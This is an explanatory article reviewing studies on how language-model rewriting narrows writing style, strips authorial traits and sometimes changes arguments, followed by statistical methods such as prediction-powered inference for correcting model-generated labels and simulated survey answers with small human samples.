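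Variance measures how much writers differ from one another. If one person's sentences average 10 words and another's average 30, the variance is 100. If rewriting brings those averages to 18 and 22, the overall average is still 20 but the variance falls to 4. Variance doesn't show who wrote what, because it would be the same if the two writers had swapped styles. Researchers therefore also test whether a program can infer an author's traits from a rewrite, or match the rewrite to its source.

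### Essays that change their minds

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated less than 40 percent of their text with the model, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

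Another model then classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30 percent of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

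People chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. The random assignment doesn't rule that out. Light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone, which could mean that light use is harmless or that people with more to say used the model less.

The second experiment avoids this problem because people and models revised the same texts. It used 86 essays that students wrote for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and told them to revise generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay or expand it.

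| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | usually under 5% | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | usually under 5% | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |

Asking the models for minimal edits hardly reduced how much they changed the essays. The students' revisions had a vocabulary divergence of about 0.2 to 0.3 from their drafts. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays' embeddings least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when revising generally, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions exceeded 0.7. On a map of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved further and in the same direction, to an area with no human essays.

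Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The rewrite reversed the comparison but still concluded that America wasn't ready, without the student's "perhaps".

Abdulhai and colleagues report, with examples, that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, though how often this happened is less certain than the shift in wording. Along with an instruction to correct only the grammar, the models had the expert's comments, in which the expert could ask for better evidence or reasoning, so some of the altered claims may have been attempts to act on those comments. But the comments can't explain everything, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more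 without them.

### Less variety, and fewer clues to the author

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) studied more than 880,000 texts and concluded that rewriting keeps the core content. Most of the texts were Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. The researchers scored each text for writing complexity and calculated the variance of the scores for each month.

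After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell in all three collections. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but then fell faster. The share of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. These are correlations over time, so changes in who was writing and what they wrote about could also have contributed.

The reported fall of 21 to 50 percent in variance comes from a separate experiment, in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Because variance squares the differences between texts, a 50 percent fall means the typical distance from the average shrinks by about 29 percent. One exception was Llama 3's grammar correction of the abstracts, which raised the variance from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

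They also rewrote texts by people whose age, politics, personality and other traits were known. Classifiers trained on the original texts then predicted these traits from the rewrites. The last column below is derived from the classifiers' F1 scores.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
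| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

After a rewrite, the classifiers also more often misclassified authors as older, male or Democrats. The drop shows that the usual clues have become less useful, not necessarily that they are gone, since a classifier trained on rewritten text might recover some of them. Whether that is a harm depends on who is reading. A psychologist looking for signs of depression loses information, and so does an employer trying to guess an applicant's politics.

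### Why one study finds altered meaning and the other doesn't

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams' different comparisons. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and measured similarity with MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model that Abdulhai and colleagues also used. The rewrites' average similarity to their originals was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, so van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed the form. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with students' revisions of the same essays. A model's rewrite can be much more similar to the original than an unrelated text is, but still much less similar than a person's revision.

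Sourati and colleagues also used embeddings, and 87 percent of their similarity scores were above 0.95. They used a different embedding model from van Nuenen, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. With either model, a rewrite can score high even if it reverses a comparison or drops a "perhaps".

The instructions differed too. Sourati and colleagues asked for rephrasing, better grammar or clearer wording. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked for essays to be completed or expanded, which required new material and produced the largest shifts. But their minimal and grammar edits also changed the essays a lot, so the instructions explain only part of the difference.

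The type of text probably matters too, because a few words can reverse an argument's conclusion, while a story or scene may not have one. One example from Sourati and colleagues describes a prisoner strapped to a chair. Asked for an academic style, the model changed the prisoner's ability to twist into "limited torsional mobility of the torso", which is absurd but describes the same event. The two teams also used different generations of models, and neither tested the other's texts. The evidence supports a limited form of both claims, that rewrites usually keep what a text is about and that some change what it argues.

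### What happens to a personal story

The stories in van Nuenen's experiment included transcribed speech, Reddit posts and written recollections, and averaged 244 words. He counted 13 features, such as contractions, commas and word length. When he asked three models to improve the stories while keeping the same meaning, all three moved each feature in the same direction.

He expressed each change as Cohen's d, the difference between averages divided by a standard deviation. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The average across the features was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Asking the models only to "rewrite" a story had about the same effect as asking them to "improve" it, so the changes don't depend on asking for improvement.

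Contractions fell by 31 percent and commas rose by 67 percent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. First-person pronouns fell by only 9 percent, far less than pronouns overall fell in the student essays, perhaps because a story about one's own life is hard to tell without "I". The models also used "because" and similar words less often and phrases such as "looking back" more often, and the narrator of a rewrite tends to recount events with the lesson already learned.

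The models seemed to move both formal and informal texts towards a common level of formality. Contractions fell most in the transcribed speech and rose slightly in the written recollections, which were already formal. Vocabulary became more varied within each story, by 53 percent on one measure, yet GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the rewrites more easily than the originals. This fits the preference for familiar text that post-training can strengthen.

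To test whether a story kept its individual style, van Nuenen had a program match each rewrite to one of the 300 originals using style alone. It found the right one for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 percent by chance. There were no rewrites by people for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this loss of style any thorough edit would cause.

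### Traces of a first language

People writing in a second language often leave traces of their first. Japanese authors, for example, may use fewer articles ("a" and "the") in English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to identify an author's language background from an abstract. The eight groups included British and American English, and each author's label was estimated from their name and institution.

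| Abstracts published | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and the later drop wasn't statistically significant. Utami and Sasano suggest neural machine translation, which became widely available in 2016, as a cause, though changes in research topics could also have contributed.

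Rewriting had a larger effect than the passage of time. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, Qwen3's F1 score fell from 0.726 to 0.462, and the share of British abstracts it recognised fell from 56 to 11 percent. These figures average over prompts ranging from light proofreading to full improvement of fluency, so they don't show the effect of proofreading alone. Real authors also rewrite selectively, so the results are an upper bound.

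Published papers on human-computer interaction don't clearly show the uniformity that appears when a model rewrites every text. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a conference in this field, published between 1982 and 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, which they take as evidence against homogenisation. But van Nuenen's rewritten stories also had more varied vocabulary, and they still became more alike because each changed in the same way. The amount of phrasing that papers share, a more direct test, started rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had returned to its historical level by 2026.

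### Editing a model's draft back towards yourself

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could edit a model's draft to sound like their own writing. The 81 participants wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it. The researchers compared the results using embeddings trained to recognise authors' styles.

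Editing moved the drafts closer to the person's own style, and more so than to other people's. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to what that person had written alone, and they varied less from person to person. Participants nevertheless considered them just as representative of their style. Writers may not notice features of the model's style once they have approved the text, or the measure may include features that don't matter to them. In either case, a writer's feeling that a text sounds right is poor evidence that the original style has survived.

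### Editing the same document again and again

An error in one edit becomes part of the text for the next. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how quickly such errors build up in real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. They paired each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is an error the model introduced.

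For each field, a program breaks the document into parts and compares them. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. The table shows how much of the original survived, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the three best of 19 models. The fourth column gives the constant loss per pair of edits that would produce the final score. A severe error is a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

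| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Average loss per pair | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 2.1% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 3.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 3.3% | 55% |

The damage is less steady than the average loss suggests. Across the models, severe errors account for about 80 percent of it. Many pairs of edits leave a document almost intact before one lowers its score by 10 to 30 points or more, so checking the first few edits can give false reassurance. Weaker models mostly delete content, while the strongest mostly keep it but introduce errors, which are harder to spot.

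GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. The damage continued beyond 20 edits, and after 100 its score in the main test was below 60. Access to tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered its score slightly, from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools would have allowed small, targeted changes, but GPT-5.4 still wrote files out directly in about half of its edits. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up, and a better one might perform better.

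These tasks involve heavy restructuring, so the rates don't apply to correcting a letter. The rates also come from models released by March 2026. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so later models probably lose less.

When a model polishes the same text repeatedly, most of the change comes in the early rounds. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) likewise found that scientific abstracts settled after a few rounds, after which the changes were mostly small and stylistic. By then the text is close to what the model would write, so the model has little left to change. Repeated translation is riskier because every step requires new wording. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), small errors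 of fact and meaning accumulated as models translated news articles back and forth.

### Keeping the edits small

Asking the model to keep the writer's voice helps somewhat. In van Nuenen's experiment, this reduced the average change by 32 percent, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to a large change. It limited what the model added more than what it removed. The rise in emotional words shrank by about 55 percent, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10 to 15 percent. A user who wants to keep "I", "because" or "can't" may therefore get better results by naming those words in the request.

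Specific instructions also help when a model corrects grammar. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that models told simply to correct grammatical errors also replace words with synonyms and rephrase correct sentences. It attributes this partly to the prompt, which states a goal without saying which edits are allowed. A prompt such as "Correct spelling, punctuation and verb forms, and change nothing else" sets a clearer limit.

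Another method is to have the model correct the text several times and keep only the edits that most versions share. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that this reduces unnecessary changes. If the model corrects a sentence five times and changes "have went" to "have gone" every time but "guy" to "man" only twice, voting keeps only the first edit. Voting can't remove an unnecessary edit that the model makes every time, so if all five versions expand "can't", the writer still loses the contraction.

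The safest workflow is to ask the model for a list of proposed edits, each with the original words, the replacement and a reason. The writer approves or rejects each one, and ordinary software applies the approved edits. Every other sentence stays as it was, because the model never reproduces it. The experiments above didn't test this workflow directly, but it removes the step in which unrequested changes arise. A tenant reading the list would easily notice "I think he knows" becoming "is clearly aware". A gradual change of style is harder to catch, since each edit can look like an improvement by itself.

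For a long document, the writer should keep the original and compare every new version with it, not just with the previous one. A program that highlights differences can make the comparison without a model. Editing in short sections also limits how much one bad edit can damage.

Models rewrite most reliably when a program can check the result. In Laban and colleagues' test, 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 edits of Python code with virtually no loss, though even the best model did this in only 11 of the 52 fields. Using a model is also reasonable for a short notice or a routine email, where formal wording does no harm and the sender can read the whole result. It is a poor choice for a witness statement, because phrases like "at 2 most nights" and "I think" are part of the evidence.

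## How can a small human sample correct a model's errors?

If a model labels 100,000 messages, nobody can check them all, but people can check a few hundred and use the results to correct averages, such as the share of messages that are complaints. This doesn't change the individual labels. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but it saves human work only if the model's output reflects real differences between cases. For simulated survey respondents, the measured savings have mostly been small.

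### Right 95 percent of the time, wrong by a factor of three

Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 messages report a safety fault. A model correctly classifies 95 percent of these messages and 95 percent of the others.

| | Report a fault | Don't report a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 190 | 490 | 680 |

The model's estimate of the share is 6.8 percent, more than three times the true 2 percent, and 72 percent of its flags are false. Messages without a fault outnumber the others 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of them produces more flags than the real faults do. Catching every real fault would raise the estimate slightly, to 6.9 percent, while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of the fault-free messages would lower it to 2.9 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also found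 that false positives cause most of the error when a category is rare.

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses two rates measured on a sample that people have checked. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

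In the example, this gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.90 = 0.02, the true 2 percent.

### What breaks the correction

The formula assumes that the error rates in the checked sample also hold for the rest of the data. This assumption fails if, for example, specificity is 95 percent in the sample but slightly different elsewhere.

| Specificity in the rest | Reported share | "Corrected" share |
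|---|---|---|
| 93% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 4.8% | −0.2% |

A two-point change doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. A change that large can easily happen if people check whichever messages are convenient. On a social platform, for example, the posts that reach the most readers may be harder to label than the posts in a convenient test set.

Chance variation in a small calibration sample can also distort the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used those rates to correct its estimate for 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 called 5 percent of those pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2 percent. It would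 be 4.6 percent if the model had misclassified one of the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three, and zero if it had misclassified five.

Researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero, which raises the average estimate. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that corrected estimates were generally unbiased, but too high when the true share was at most 5 percent and specificity was at most 95 percent, as in the safety example.

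The correction is also unstable when the model is weak, because dividing by a small denominator magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The denominator is 0.90 in the example and zero for a model that flags at random. In Fiedler's (2026) *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large marked two other models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

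For very rare categories, it helps to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police crash reports, where only about one case in a thousand qualifies. It applied the correction only within a group of reports already marked as hits, where real cases are common, though this can't recover cases outside the group. If the model flags nothing, no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) encountered this with a model that checked conversations for problems. A count of zero could mean either that the batch had no faults or that the model missed them all.

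### When a regression can use the labels as they are

Researchers often want to relate labels to other variables, such as the writer's age or party. According to Yang and Wang, a regression of model labels on these variables is unbiased if the labels' errors average zero for every combination of the variables' values. In a study of two sexes and three age groups, the average error has to be zero in all six combinations.

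A model's errors can average zero overall while its estimates for particular groups are still wrong. For example, a simulated town can match the real town's total support for a bus lane but show no difference between bus commuters and drivers, even if the real groups disagree.

Even random mistakes break the condition when labels are yes or no. If a model flips 15 percent of labels at random, a group with a true "yes" share of 50 percent stays at 50, but a group at 30 percent rises to 36 because it has more "no" labels than "yes" labels to flip. The measured difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 14.

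Such errors also make a result look more certain than it is. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated labels that were 90 percent accurate. When they used those labels in a regression, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent. Labelling more texts this way would make the problem worse, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong value.

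### Adding back the average gap

People can correct an average without working out why the model errs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this as follows:

estimate = model's average over all cases + average of (human answer − model answer) in a random checked sample

Suppose a model labels 58 percent of 100,000 messages as complaints. People then check 500 of the messages at random and label 50 percent of them as complaints, while the model had labeled 56 percent of the same 500 that way. The model's figure for the sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the messages is 52 percent. The model must not have been trained on the checked messages. Fang and colleagues also advise against using them as examples in the prompt, since the model would do unusually well on them.

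The gain over using the 500 human labels alone depends on the variance of the gap:

variance of the estimate = gap variance / checked cases + variance of model answers / all cases

Human yes-or-no answers that split about evenly have a variance of 0.25. If the model disagrees with people on about a tenth of the messages, the difference between human and model answers has a variance of about 0.10. With 500 human-checked messages and a very large number of model labels, sampling error in those labels adds almost nothing, and the variance of the corrected estimate is about 0.10 / 500 = 0.0002. Human answers alone would need 0.25 / 0.0002 = 1,250 messages to match that. With only 10,000 model labels, their sampling error matters more, and the 500 checked messages give the same precision as about 1,110 human answers alone.

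| Gap variance | What 500 checked cases are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,500 human answers |
| 0.10 | 1,250 |
| 0.25 | 500 |
| 0.50 | 250 |

Adding the model's labels stops helping once the gap varies as much as the human answers do. The last row shows what would happen if a model labeled each message by flipping a fair coin. Including those labels would halve the value of the human work.

A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by multiplying the model's answers by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of zero, the estimate is the human average. With the best weight and many model answers, the share of variance removed equals the square of the correlation between human and model answers. The model's answers therefore help only if they vary with people's, so a model that gives everyone the correct average removes no variance. Ratings that are all two points too high can still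 remove a lot, because a constant error is easy to subtract.

### The same idea in a regression

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, extends the correction to regressions. The language model labels every text, and experts label a random sample in which each text had a known chance of selection. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert label from the language model's label and other facts about the text, always making its predictions for texts it didn't learn from. Each text gets an adjusted outcome, and the researchers run their regression on those:

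adjusted outcome = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to texts that the experts labelled. If they label 100 of 10,000 texts, each text has a 1 percent chance of being labelled. When the prediction for a labelled text is 0.9 and the expert label is 0, the adjusted outcome is 0.9 − 0.9 / 0.01 = −89.1. This number makes no sense as a label, but the text represents a hundred like it, and the adjusted outcomes average to the right value across the whole collection.

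Researchers can give some texts a higher chance of being selected for expert checking, so that they check more of the texts that matter most to them. But every text needs some chance of selection, because the experts can't find errors in a group that is never sampled. Fang and colleagues recommend checking a set of texts balanced across categories, which is useful for measuring accuracy. To correct a total with such a set, researchers also need to know each text's chance of selection.

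Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. The table shows results for three of them, using 100 expert labels and labels from flan-ul2, an older open model. Typical errors are in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Typical error, model only | Typical error, experts only | Typical error, corrected | Intervals containing the truth, model only | Intervals containing the truth, corrected |
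|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% | 96.2% |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67.2% | 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.0% | 94.8% |

For misinformation, the improvement from 5.0 to 4.3 is about what 35 extra expert labels would achieve. For toxicity, the model adds almost nothing, but the correction keeps its errors from making the estimate worse. On the emotion task, estimates from the uncorrected labels were closer to the truth on average than the corrected ones, but their intervals missed it a third of the time. The uncorrected labels might therefore be enough for a researcher who only wants a good guess, but they are unsuitable when the uncertainty has to be reported.

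The method assumes that the experts are right and that the whole collection is available at the time of sampling. The model may make different errors on messages that arrive next year.

### What simulated respondents save

The same correction works for surveys if the model answers for everyone and a random sample of people also answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested it on questions about daily calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court, using four models, including GPT-4o mini, and four ways of simulating respondents. Without correction, the simulated averages differed from the true values by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the error fell to about 3 to 5 percent.

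A random sample of 100 people would give an unbiased answer without any model, so the fairer measure is how many extra people would have improved the estimate as much as the model did. The average was between 1 and 7 people, and the best case was 14. When the researchers gave the simulated answers full weight, the 100 human answers were only as useful as 57 to 68 would have been without the model. A correction for the whole population can also increase the error for one group. On the calorie question, the correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

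A model can also help decide which questions need the most interviews. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, define a question's rectification difficulty as the variance that remains after the best use of the model's answers. The number of respondents for each question should be proportional to the square root of its difficulty. If two equally important questions have difficulties of 0.09 and 0.25, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.5, so the first should get 300 of 800 interviews and the second 500. A new question's difficulty is unknown in advance, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan use earlier surveys to predict it from the question's wording.

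This plan needed about 11 percent fewer human answers on one survey and 10 percent fewer on another than splitting respondents equally between questions and using no model. Most of the saving came from moving respondents between questions. With an equal split, adding the model's answers reduced the squared error by only 3.6 percent on the first survey and 1.5 percent on the second. The best weight for the model's answers was zero on 26 of 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of 133 in the second.

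### Twins that match the average and save nothing

Digital twins should do better, since each draws on one person's earlier answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this on 12 experiments, each comparing two conditions. The relevant measure is how closely the twins' answers correlate with those of the people they model, among people in the same condition.

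In an experiment on how a choice is framed, the twins' effect was fairly close to people's (0.94 versus 0.76 standard deviations), but the correlation was 0.003, so the twins could save no interviews. In another experiment, the twins' effect was in the wrong direction, but the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the twelve experiments. Human answers could correct the direction, and the twins could then save up to 6.7 percent of the interviews (0.26²).

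A study that has recruited 90 percent of its planned sample would need a correlation of about 0.32 to make up for the missing 10 percent, since 0.32² is about 0.10. None of the twelve experiments had a correlation that high. Wang and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8, on how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, where knowing a person's party should help. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9 percent.

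### Counting a simulation as extra respondents

Another approach uses a model's past accuracy to decide how much its estimate should count. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulator as worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a random sample of r people. The best way to combine it with a real survey is to count its estimate as if it came from r extra people. If a survey of 100 people gives 55 percent and a simulator worth 25 respondents gives 65 percent, the combined estimate is 57 percent.

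A test of 16 models used 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained. The weakest model was as accurate as a poll of 7 people, and the strongest as accurate as a poll of 49. The strongest model would typically be off by about 7 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and adding it to a poll of 1,000 people would give the accuracy of a poll of 1,049. Combining all 16 models only matched a poll of 50 people, because the models make largely the same mistakes.

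Adding real answers from the same survey helped more. On weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 31 people without any survey results, and about 50 when its prompt included the results for half the questions. The gain was largest for subgroups, such as an age group or a party's voters. Giving the model the result for the whole population raised the equivalent sample from 27 members of the subgroup to 163. Many polls interview fewer people than that in a small group, so simulation could save substantial work here.

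### Does a match with past data justify new questions?

Some researchers use simulations without any human answers to the question they are studying. They first show that a model reproduces known results, then treat it as a substitute for people in related studies. This approach appeals to them because it could let them study people who are hard to recruit or who lived in the past.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that a good record can't support a confirmatory claim, meaning one that tests a hypothesis rather than suggesting it. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set two conditions for simply replacing human answers:

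- The model's training data must not contain any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise. Otherwise, its success may come from recall.
- The replacement must leave unchanged the population averages that determine the result. Small errors can still bias a regression if they vary with an explanatory variable.

A researcher can meet the first condition by using a model whose training data is public, or by asking about events that happened after the model was trained. The second condition is much harder to meet, because only human answers to the new question can show whether it holds, and a researcher with enough of those answers would have little need for the simulation.

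Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only as informative as 13 to 79 people on six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model may have memorised survey results. Hullman and colleagues point out that in Cui and colleagues' replication of psychology experiments, models found significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none, about the same as the highest rate at which they detected real effects. If a model had both of those rates, a positive result from it would be almost no evidence that an effect was real.

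Past data can support a more limited claim if researchers define the new cases in advance. For an economic game, they could list every combination of stakes and number of players, run a random selection of them with people, and estimate the model's accuracy on the whole list with a margin of error. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the cases.

For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues want researchers to collect human answers in the study itself and combine them with the simulated ones, using a method such as prediction-powered inference. They accept uncorrected simulations for exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question or choosing which designs to test on people. They concede that the corrected methods have brought only small gains so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the same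 precision as at most 11,275 human decisions.

Their standard is right for a claim about one particular effect, but a model's record still has some value. Bang and colleagues set the models' weights using six survey programmes and applied them to a seventh, where 100 real respondents plus the models were as accurate as 123 respondents alone. A good record can therefore justify giving a simulation a small weight across many similar questions, but it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate on any one of them, since a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A second model is also a poor check, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

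### Uses with nothing to average

A shopper who asks a model to choose one washing machine can't use any of these corrections. Tests may show that the model picks a poor product 8 percent of the time, but not whether it has done so this time. A company that makes 10,000 such purchases could correct its estimate of how many were poor, but that wouldn't change what it had bought. An employer may find that a model marks older applicants two points too low on average. Adding two points to each of their scores corrects the average, but an applicant whom the model marked ten points too low is still marked eight points too low.

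When a model plays a character, there is also no single correct human answer to measure its error against, because many different lines could suit, say, a detective in a given scene. Readers could rate a random sample of replies to estimate how often the model breaks character. That would help a game studio choose between models, but it wouldn't improve the replies that players see.
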